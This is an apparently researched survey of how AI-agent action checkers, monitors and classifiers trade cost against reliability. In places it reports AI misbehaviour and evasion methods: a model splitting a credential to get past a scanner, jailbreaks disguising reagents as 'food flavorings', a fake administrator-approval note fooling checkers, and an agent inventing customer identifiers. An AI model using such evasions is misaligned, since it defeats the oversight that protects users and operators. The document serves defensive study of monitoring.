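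A builder needs all three figures. Only the average, multiplied by the number of calls, gives the total delay. The median describes a typical call, and the slowest 1% shows how often a user will think the agent has frozen. If slow calls occur independently, a run of 200 calls has an 87% chance of including at least one that takes 10 seconds or more. Where the software denies an action because the checker gave no verdict in time, as Anthropic's does, a very slow check also causes a false alarm.

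The average delay can be very different from the delay in any single run. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles most actions with fast checks and sends only 3.1% to a language model, which takes 1.2 seconds. A typical run has two actions to check, so the average added delay is 0.073 seconds. But about 94% of such runs would be delayed by less than a hundredth of a second, and the rest by more than a second.

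Delays also depend on how busy the checker is. As the load on *Persona Guardrail*'s classifier rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median delay rose from 19 to 25 milliseconds. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of checks finish, rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, exceeding the developers' target of 100 at 30 requests a second. These figures exclude network delay, which would add to a user's wait.

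### Missing figures

Few papers include enough data to count the tokens, time and lost work involved in checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and compared the reported overhead of six systems that check agents as they run. It found a figure in usable units for only one, AgentSpec, which takes milliseconds per rule. It also found that none of the studies reported the effect on the time a whole task takes.

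The count is too harsh on at least two systems. Dantas and colleagues list ProbGuard's overhead as unquantified, but Wang and Wei give it in milliseconds. For LlamaFirewall they list only "production latency", but Chennabasappa and colleagues timed both PromptGuard 2 and CodeShield, a scanner for insecure code that takes under 70 milliseconds on 90% of inputs and can exceed 300 on the rest. The finding about whole tasks is better supported, since neither paper gives a delay per task. The systematic search ended in May 2026, so it missed *TraceGrant* and *StepGuard*, both from August, which report overhead for whole tasks.

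Without figures for whole tasks, claims that checks add little overhead usually rest on the time one check takes. That is good enough for coded rules, since ten rules at a millisecond each add two seconds to 200 actions. But it is a poor guide to the overhead of a language model that rereads a long record, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Claims that checks add a lot of overhead generalize too far from one design. DRIFT's multiple of 7.3 was measured with an old model on short tasks, and Progent's multiple on the same tasks was 1.2. A company choosing a checker would learn more by running a sample of its own jobs with and without it, and dividing the tokens, minutes and interruptions by the number of jobs the agent finished correctly.

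## Measuring how much reliability the checks add

Counting the jobs an agent finishes correctly is also a way to measure what the checks achieve. The catch rate alone is not enough, because a checker that stops 89% of bad actions can more than double the share of long runs that end without harm, or leave it almost unchanged. This depends on whether bad actions come singly or in bursts, and on what the agent does after the checker blocks one.

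### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose each action has a probability q of being bad and the checker catches a share r of the bad ones. An action is then both bad and uncaught with probability q(1 − r), and over n actions:

Chance of no uncaught bad action = (1 − q(1 − r))^n

The table applies this to an agent that takes one bad action in 1,000 on average (q = 0.1%).

| Catch rate | Clean runs of 1,000 actions | Clean runs of 10,000 actions |
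|---|---|---|
| No checker | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 82% | 14% |
| 89% | 90% | 33% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

When q is small, the formula is close to e^(−nq(1 − r)), where nq(1 − r) is the average number of uncaught bad actions in a run. Halving the agent's rate of bad actions, q, therefore raises reliability as much as halving the checker's miss rate, 1 − r. An agent that runs ten times as long needs a checker with one-tenth the miss rate to stay equally reliable.

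*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of what checks can guarantee, derives the same formula. The formula requires three conditions, all of which real agents can break: whether one action is bad must not depend on the others, the checker's errors must be independent, and a block must not change what the agent proposes next.

Suppose that one run in 100 contains 100 bad actions and the other 99 contain none. The average is still one bad action per 1,000, but 99% of runs are now clean without a checker. In the bad run, a checker that catches 89% of bad actions has less than one chance in 100,000 of stopping all 100, so the share of clean runs stays at 99%. The checker may still be worth having if each of the 89 actions it stops would have done separate damage.

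Retries also weaken the checker, because an agent may respond to a block by trying another version of the same bad action. If the checker misses each version 11% of the time and the agent tries up to five, one gets through 44% of the time. The chance of a clean 1,000-action run then falls from 90% to 64%.

Adding another checker with the same catch rate helps only if it misses different actions. Two checkers that each miss 11% of bad actions would together miss 1.2% if their misses are independent, but still 11% if they miss the same actions. Ray shows that their separate catch rates are not enough to tell which case applies. Two copies of one model reading the same text are likely to miss many of the same actions.

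### Safe success in *The Verifier Tax*

An agent can avoid every bad action and still fail its task, so a builder also needs to know how often it finishes the task without breaking a rule. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and it has to follow company rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order.

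They compared three designs. Tool-Calling runs whatever the model proposes. Triad adds a planner, which chooses the next step, and a checker, which reviews the resulting action using general instructions. Triad-Safety also gives the checker the company's rules. Each design uses one model for every role. The agent can revise a refused proposal, but after three refusals in one turn the software accepts the last proposal so that the conversation can continue.

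Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times under every design, for a total of 2,970 runs. A run counted as a success if the database ended in the correct state, and as a safe success if the agent also broke no rules. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
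|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The checked designs made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and at least doubled token use. Part of that increase comes from the planner, but the study didn't include a design with a planner and no checker, so the checker's share is unknown. The checker intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, yet safe success never rose above 5.3%.

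Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without the checks, so they did not cause these low figures. In all eight comparisons, it was the same or higher with the checks. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe the finding as enforcement reducing safe success, but the table does not support this. A more accurate summary is that the checks used a lot of computation and achieved very little.

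Invented identifiers were the main reason. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to share identifying details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the search, and the agent completed the task. That run had no checker, but a checker might well have allowed the search, because its instructions required it to approve tools that look up customers. Sah and colleagues counted a violation of this type in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. The 94% interception rate comes from the same model and shop, so it probably leaves out many of the violations their audit counted afterwards.

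Sah and colleagues propose a coded rule that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result. The rule would also have to accept identifiers that the customer supplies, or the agent could never make its first search.

They also report that in nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and looped or stalled. But these agents usually failed even without a refusal. Runs with a refusal and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Success fell to 7.7% only when a run had both. For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the reported recovery rate of zero after a safety refusal is based on three cases.

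Accepting an action after three refusals had very little effect on the number of successes. It happened in 28 of the 1,980 checked runs, and ending those runs instead would have removed one success.

Some blocks worked well. In one case, an airline customer asked for a full refund and claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the record showed an older booking that no longer qualified. The checker blocked the refund and cited the cancellation rule. The agent explained the rule, kept to it when the customer insisted, and passed the case to a person.

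### Stronger models and exact rules

Nobody has replicated these figures, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding "Very Low", the lowest rating on their scale. They cite another benchmark with a similar pattern, in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while respecting every safety constraint, but that benchmark had no checker blocking actions.

Stronger models do far better on τ-bench. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-5 completed 66.1% of tasks within the rules without checks and 70.6% with the paper's checker, Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. The two teams define violations differently, so their rates of safe success are not strictly comparable. But the small models completed at most 28.7% of tasks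 even counting those where they broke the rules, so much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

Agent-C uses coded rules about the sequence of actions. For example, before an agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up a user who owns that order. When a proposed call breaks a rule, the software blocks it and has the model generate another. The rise in completed tasks is more informative than Agent-C's perfect compliance, which follows from its design because the same rules define a violation and block it.

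The type of checker matters for weaker models too. Qwen3-32B, an open model, completed 25.5% of the retail tasks within the rules without a checker. It completed 9.6% with DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against written policies, and 53.3% with Agent-C. A small agent can therefore recover from refusals if the rules are exact and the software helps it find an allowed action. Sah and colleagues' results apply to small models checking themselves with loosely worded instructions, and are weak evidence about the best agents or the best checkers.

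Language-model checkers trained for the job can also stop many attacks with little loss in task completion. On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, *StepGuard* cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while task completion fell by 2.8 percentage points.

### More computation for the checker

A builder can try to raise the catch rate by letting the checker think longer. Trębacz and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's code reviewer, which examines a finished code change before it joins the main project. They collected serious bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They then had a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, examine the same changes under a range of token budgets, and counted how many of the known bugs it found at each budget.

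The reviewer found a large share of the errors in the code with a small fraction of the tokens used to write it. Trębacz and colleagues' explanation is that writing a correct change can require a broad search through possible solutions, while showing that a change is wrong requires finding only one fault. Giving the reviewer more tokens mostly improved its calibration and reduced its false alarms.

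As the budget shrank, however, the reviewer's performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. This makes it harder to save computation on checking agents, because the reviewer with a small budget was weakest on the kind of code it would mostly review. The study doesn't establish why, but the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so it may have missed some of the mistakes it tended to make.

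A reviewer's reliability depends on what it can see as well as how long it thinks. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole code repository and could run code than when it saw only the changed lines, which is the fastest method.

The test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had already found, so it probably overstates the share of all bugs that the new reviewer would catch. Suppose known types make up 60% of an agent's bad actions, and a checker catches 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its true catch rate is 62%. The chance of a clean result in the 1,000-action run above is then 68%, compared with the 90% we would estimate from a test on the known types alone.

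### Harm that builds up over several actions

A check that judges each action accurately can still miss harm that several actions cause together. Suppose a rule limits each bank transfer to $500 and an agent sends ten transfers of $450 to the same person. Each transfer passes the check, although together they move $4,500 out of the account.

According to *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, existing checkers typically judge each decision independently, so they have difficulty detecting risks that build up over several harmless-looking actions. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) names two benchmarks, TraceSafe and ATBench, that test checkers on complete runs, including on risks that emerge only across steps.

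*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model that OpenAI used internally for long tasks took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to outcomes nobody would have approved. In one case, a scanner blocked the model for including a login credential, and the model got past it by splitting the credential into pieces. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops and can pause the session.

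A checker with the full history could stop the transfers once their total passed a limit, but it would have no reason to stop the first one. As Dantas and colleagues point out, a check made before one action cannot assess actions the agent has not yet generated.

Ray works out which rules such a checker can enforce perfectly. He first assumes that it can store the history it needs and always gets correct answers to questions of fact. Under those assumptions, it can enforce a rule without ever blocking a compliant run if every violation becomes final at some identifiable action. One such rule is a daily limit on the total sent to each recipient, since the checker can keep running totals and refuse any transfer that would exceed the limit. Another is "Send nothing after the user withdraws access."

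A checker cannot enforce the rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment" by blocking actions. It has to allow or block each payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A builder could instead require the confirmation before the payment, which a checker can enforce. The rule "the agent must eventually finish the task" has the same form as the original payment rule, so blocking actions cannot guarantee that the task is completed.

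### Guarantees from a fallible checker

Many rules depend on judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information. A language model will sometimes misjudge these cases, so the guarantee becomes statistical. In Ray's method, the builder chooses an acceptable chance δ of an unsafe run and divides it by the number of actions, H. The builder uses known bad actions to set the checker strictly enough that it misses at most δ/H of them on average. The chance of an unsafe run stays at or below δ, even if misses are correlated, as long as future bad actions resemble the known ones.

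To keep the chance of missing a bad action to 5% over 1,000 actions, the checker can miss at most 0.005% of bad actions, or one in 20,000. Certifying that rate by this method would require the checker to catch every one of about 20,000 known bad actions. Calibrating the checker on complete runs instead avoids dividing the 5% by the number of actions, H, but the builder needs recorded runs that resemble future ones.

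With too few examples, the method satisfies its guarantee by blocking everything. Ray scored 23 models on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones, using half the set to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. Certifying a 5% miss rate takes at least 19 malicious examples, and half the set has only 17 or 18, so every model blocked everything. At a 10% target, one of the better models missed 1% of malicious instructions but also blocked 78% of ordinary ones.

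An attacker can void the guarantee by making new bad actions look different from the known ones. Ray tested 11 models this way by adding a short note to the text they judged, claiming that an administrator had given approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them.

### Testing a checker

A useful test needs bad actions that resemble what the agent will do in practice, and past incidents are the best source of these. With its new monitor in place, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. But the model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replays, so the test could not show what the monitor would have done in each original incident.

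Real examples of bad actions are scarce. If one action in 1,000 is bad, finding 50 means reviewing about 50,000 actions. Synthetic examples can supplement them, and the most informative ones come in matched pairs. *StepGuard*'s training data contains safe and unsafe runs that share a context but differ in the action at the risky step, so a checker can't tell them apart by reacting to an alarming topic.

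Ray built pairs with identical actions and instructions, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted tool result. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1%, barely better than guessing. Results on synthetic and real actions should be reported separately, because invented misconduct may be easier to spot.

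The test also needs a baseline run of the same tasks without the checker. Ray ran an agent through 949 simulated attack attempts under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter checker | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter checker | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

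The smaller checker prevented 91% of the successful attacks, but blocking 78% of calls at random would also stop most attacks that depend on a single call. The test should also include alternatives that take little compute, such as repeating the user's request to the agent.

Scoring a checker on stored runs doesn't measure its full effect, because a block changes what the agent does next. In a paired test of 389 tasks, Ray found 29 attacks that succeeded only without the larger checker and 22 that succeeded only with it. He attributes the 22 to how the agent responded to being blocked, though chance differences between runs could explain some of them. He recommends that developers report the miss rate and false alarm rate at the setting they will use, say whether the agent learns of a block, and run the same tasks with and without the checker.

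Small tests leave wide uncertainty. For a measured catch rate p from m bad actions, the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works for small samples, gives a 95% range of:

(p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96

The last column below carries that range into the formula for the 1,000-action run.

| Bad actions caught | 95% range for the catch rate | Chance of a clean run |
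|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 60% to 94% |
| 89 of 100 | 81% to 94% | 83% to 94% |
| 890 of 1,000 | 87% to 91% | 88% to 91% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

Sah and colleagues saw no recoveries in three cases, which by the same formula is compatible with a true recovery rate from 0% to 56%. To support a claim that a checker catches at least 99% of bad actions, a builder would need to test it on about 380 bad actions with no misses.

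The interval is valid only if the test cases are independent, and bad actions from the same run rarely are. If 100 bad actions come from five runs, the checker may have faced only about five distinct situations, in which case the range in the table is far too narrow.

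## Making each check cheaper

A checker that passes a large enough test may still be too slow or too expensive to run on every action. A builder can call it less often, replace it with something smaller than a language model, or train the agent so that there is less to catch. Each method saves computation but has a drawback, usually a lower catch rate.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap checker on every action and an expensive one only on the actions that the cheap one flags. Every action costs c1, and a share φ of the actions also costs c2:

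Average cost per action = c1 + φ·c2

Suppose the first checker reviews every action using 1% as much computation as the agent, and the second, which uses 30%, reviews only the 5.5% of actions that the first flags. Together they use an average of 1% + 0.055 × 30%, or 2.65%, as much computation as the agent. This is about one-eleventh of what running the second checker on every action would use.

Bad actions are rare, so nearly all flagged actions are harmless, and φ is close to the cheap checker's false alarm rate. A false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check, so the builder can set the cheap checker to flag anything doubtful. Flagging 20% of actions would raise the average cost to 7%, which is still less than a quarter of 30%.

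The builder needs that margin because the expensive checker never sees an action that the cheap one passed. If the cheap checker flags a share r1 of the bad actions and the expensive one blocks a share r2 of those:

Final catch rate = r1 × r2

Since r2 is at most 1, the final catch rate can't exceed r1. If the cheap checker flags only 80% of bad actions, at least 20% get through however good the expensive one is. Flagged actions also take longer, since they wait for both checkers.

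False alarm rates multiply in the same way, so the cascade raises fewer false alarms. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes slightly outperformed its compute-heavy second stage used alone, because the lighter first stage had already passed prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. But they used a fixed set of test prompts, and warn that an attacker could search for inputs that reliably get past the weak first stage.

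### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented reduction in the compute needed for a check comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These guard a model against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, and focus on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

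*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that uses one classifier to screen the user's prompt and another to screen the model's answer as it is generated, so it can stop a harmful answer midway. The system increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

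People also spent over 3,000 hours attacking a guarded model without finding a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly every question in a domain. But they attacked an earlier prototype, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes as refusing often and needing a lot of computation. The 23.7% overhead is therefore for a later system that uses less computation than the one that withstood those attacks.

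Attackers later got past the classifiers because each one read only half of the conversation. For example, they told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

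| System | Computation (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first stage of the two-stage cascade cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the average cost was 43% of the second stage's cost (0.33 + 0.10), and the first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that. Passing on less traffic would have saved little, so the next step was to make the first stage cheaper.

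To reduce the computation each check needs, Cunningham, Wei and their colleagues used a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to give a harmfulness score. They estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

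A conversation labelled harmful may begin harmlessly. To keep the probe from learning to flag innocent openings, the team averaged its score over 16 tokens during training and gave the most weight to the tokens where it was most confident of harm. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with this classifier worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

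In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of 5.5% of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything, about an eighth of the earlier 43%. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

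Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any design in the table. Compared with the old system, the reduction is about 29-fold. A more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three in the 40-fold reduction and the probe for a factor of about eight, which leaves a factor of less than two for the original cascade. The paper gives the final overhead as about 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a smaller model.

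Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Cunningham's team rebuilt the old system for the table and set it to a different threshold. That version refused only 0.073%, so the drop from it to 0.05% is just under a third.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But with only one serious vulnerability found, the 95% range for the rate extends to 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the old system's 0.019. Experts outside the bug bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

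Both generations of classifiers test for harmful content, not for whether an action fits a user's goal. Instructions for making a nerve agent are forbidden whoever asks, so Anthropic can train one probe and apply it to all traffic. A command to delete branches on a shared server can be right for one programmer and wrong for another, so a probe would have to detect a mismatch between the action and the request. The work on Constitutional Classifiers didn't test whether a probe can detect such a mismatch from a model's activations.

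Cascades also work for coding agents, and Anthropic uses a two-stage checker for its own. But how much this reduces computation depends on how much the first stage can safely pass. Few chatbot conversations involve anything close to weapons, while a coding agent may constantly edit, delete and install things, so the first stage may have to flag more. If it had to flag 40% of actions, the cascade in the first example would use 13% as much computation as the agent, instead of 2.65%.

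Probes require access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model through an API usually don't have. A developer also has to train a new probe for each new model. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### Rules in code

A check written as a rule in code doesn't need a model call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules, which add only milliseconds. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient isn't a verified family member (the condition), the software asks the user to confirm (the response). It can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have a language model reconsider, though the last option requires a model call.

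Hand-written rules stopped every hazardous action in ten categories of household task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. On deliberately risky coding instructions, the rules stopped 333 programs. The researchers inspected these by hand and judged 58 harmless. The coding test included no ordinary instructions, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate for everyday work.

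Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they tested. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of cases caught 87.26% of the risky code and 70.96% of the household hazards in the remaining cases. The o1 rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

Some rules depend on earlier actions as well as the current one. Agent-C, the checker that raised the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks, keeps a record of every tool call and its result. It translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true, then tests whether the proposed call would break a rule.

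One shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card they had paid with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions included the policy. Agent-C looked up the original payment method in the shop's database and blocked the refund. With open models, Agent-C can reject a call while the model is still writing it. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request the whole call again after rejecting one.

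AgentSpec and Agent-C differ in which policies they can express. Kamath and colleagues encoded the same policies in both and tested them with open models. Average compliance was 37.79% without a checker, 73.8% with the language-model checker DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. They attribute part of Agent-C's advantage to its access to the data behind the tools. Someone has to write the functions that look up this data, and Agent-C's guarantee holds only if no other program changes the data in the meantime.

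A goal can become a rule if a program can use the proposed call, the earlier calls and the stored data to decide whether an action complies. Limits on amounts, recipients, files and the order of steps all qualify. Goals like "write a tactful reply" or "remove whatever nobody needs" don't. For many other goals, a rule can only approximate what the user wants. For example, a rule against deleting any server branch that the user hasn't named would also block a clear request to delete every branch that a former colleague left behind.

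Translating a goal into a rule can also introduce mistakes. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic about translating policies into Agent-C's language, but their shop and airline policies were already fairly precise. A person still has to review the translation, because an agent can follow a rule perfectly even when the rule doesn't match what the user meant.

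### A small predictive model

A small trained model can cover risks that are hard to write as rules and still run much faster than a language model that writes out its reasoning. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far and updates it at each step. Its work per check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the record, as it does for a language-model checker. From the summary and the proposed action, the model predicts the state that would follow and estimates both the risk that the action will do immediate harm and the risk that the run is drifting towards harm. If either estimate is too high, the software stops the action.

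A DreamGuard check takes 25 milliseconds on average on a single high-end graphics processor, which adds up to five seconds over 200 actions. GuardAgent, which reasons with a language model, took more than 250 times as long per check. But DreamGuard doesn't give a reason for its decision, so a blocked agent has less information to help it find another approach.

DreamGuard's accuracy depends heavily on whether the work resembles its training data. On held-out runs from the benchmark that supplied that data, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the safe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same settings, it caught 74% to 77% and wrongly flagged 9.8% to 29.4%. The first benchmark's percentages are multiples of 1/27, so the 3.7% is probably one false alarm in 27 safe runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

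Lin and colleagues also let it guard a live GPT-5.1 agent on 100 short cases, 48 of them unsafe. With the guard, the agent handled 35 of the unsafe cases safely, up from 9, and completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks, down from 49. With another guard model, TS-Guard, the agent completed the same number of harmless tasks and handled 32 unsafe cases safely, so this test shows little difference between the two guards.

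DreamGuard reads the user's instruction, but its training labels mark hazards, not departures from the user's goal. To catch overeager actions, a builder would need examples of them and thresholds set for the new kind of work. Lin and colleagues also suggest recalibrating on data from the intended setting.

### Moving the cost into training

A developer can also evaluate an agent's decisions carefully during training, so that the agent needs less evaluation in operation. Paul Christiano makes this argument in an essay hosted by Arbital, a site for writing on AI alignment. Evaluating a decision that took a minute might take several hours and hundreds of calls to AI assistants. But if the developer uses the evaluations only for training, the trained agent can act immediately, with no added overhead.

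Nor does the developer have to evaluate every decision in training. Suppose a cheap score R, such as whether the task succeeded, is available for every attempt, and a careful evaluation would give the score A. The agent always receives R. On a randomly chosen fraction ε of attempts, the developer also obtains A and adds a correction of (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then:

R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A

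On average, the agent therefore gets the same reward as if the developer had evaluated every attempt. If a careful evaluation costs as much as 50 attempts and the developer evaluates one attempt in 1,000, training costs 5% more. But each correction is then multiplied by 1,000, which makes learning erratic unless R is usually close to A. To make the corrections smaller, Christiano suggests training a model to predict A and using its prediction in place of R.

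Christiano's argument requires A to reflect everything about the user's values that the agent itself can detect. If the agent knows that a deletion will hurt a colleague and the evaluator can't find out, training may reward the deletion. He calls the argument informal and presents low overhead as a realistic aim, not an established result. He also thinks society could probably cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or even twice as much.

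Random sampling is weakest at catching rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 is disastrous and the developer evaluates one in 1,000, an evaluator will see a disaster about once in every 100 million decisions. Christiano proposes choosing important cases to evaluate, which works if the developer can recognise them in advance.

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The agent then does part of the checker's job itself, but it still uses tokens on this reasoning each time.

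Training that makes bad actions ten times rarer can help a long run as much as a checker that catches 90% of them. But problems with training are slower to correct than problems with a separate checker. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that building protection into the main model can affect its other abilities, makes problems harder to patch and further complicates training.

Recent models still make many mistakes that checks could catch. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5 followed the rules 83.7% of the time without a checker, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.4%. In the live DreamGuard test, GPT-5.1 alone handled fewer than one in five unsafe cases safely. Those cases were chosen to be difficult, so the result is little evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Newer models may do better on the same tests.

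Training can also guard against some risky actions much better than others. When Wang and colleagues gave their coding agent 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, it ran no code for any of them, so the rules had nothing to block. Given 30 instructions to fetch content from risky websites, it tried to run code for 26. A builder who measured this for their own agent could check deletions less and web requests more, but would need to measure again whenever the underlying model changed.

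## Choosing which actions are checked before they run

A builder who knows where an agent tends to go wrong can leave its other actions unchecked. Skipping a check avoids all of its tokens and delay, which can save more than any improvement to the checker, but nothing stops an unchecked action if the builder has misjudged it. Two widely used coding agents choose which actions to check in different ways. Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode that sorts actions by type and checks the types Anthropic considers risky. OpenAI's Codex keeps the agent in a sandbox that limits the files and network connections it can use, and its Auto-review checks only the actions that need to go beyond those limits.

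### Why both companies replaced approval prompts

In both products, the checker does a job that a person used to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) says that Claude Code previously asked users by default to approve every file write and shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Users approved 93% of these prompts when Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people had stopped reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They seem to read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

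Many users avoided the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users similarly allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program an agent might write.

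*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding products, all using the model GLM-5.2, on programming tasks with misleading or malicious material planted in the files and tools. Turning off the prompts that ask a person to approve actions raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work without the prompts, which helps explain why people turn them off. The paper didn't test having a second model answer the prompts, as Anthropic and OpenAI chose to do.

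### The three tiers of auto mode

Auto mode sorts each action into one of three tiers. The first tier contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also contains commands the user has allowed through narrow rules. Auto mode suspends very broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands run unchecked. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project, which a person can review and undo through version control. Actions in these two tiers run without a model check. The third tier contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project, and these all go to the checker.

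The checker is a cascade of two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same text and reasons about it before deciding. The stages' prompts differ only in the final instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all of the first's cached computation.

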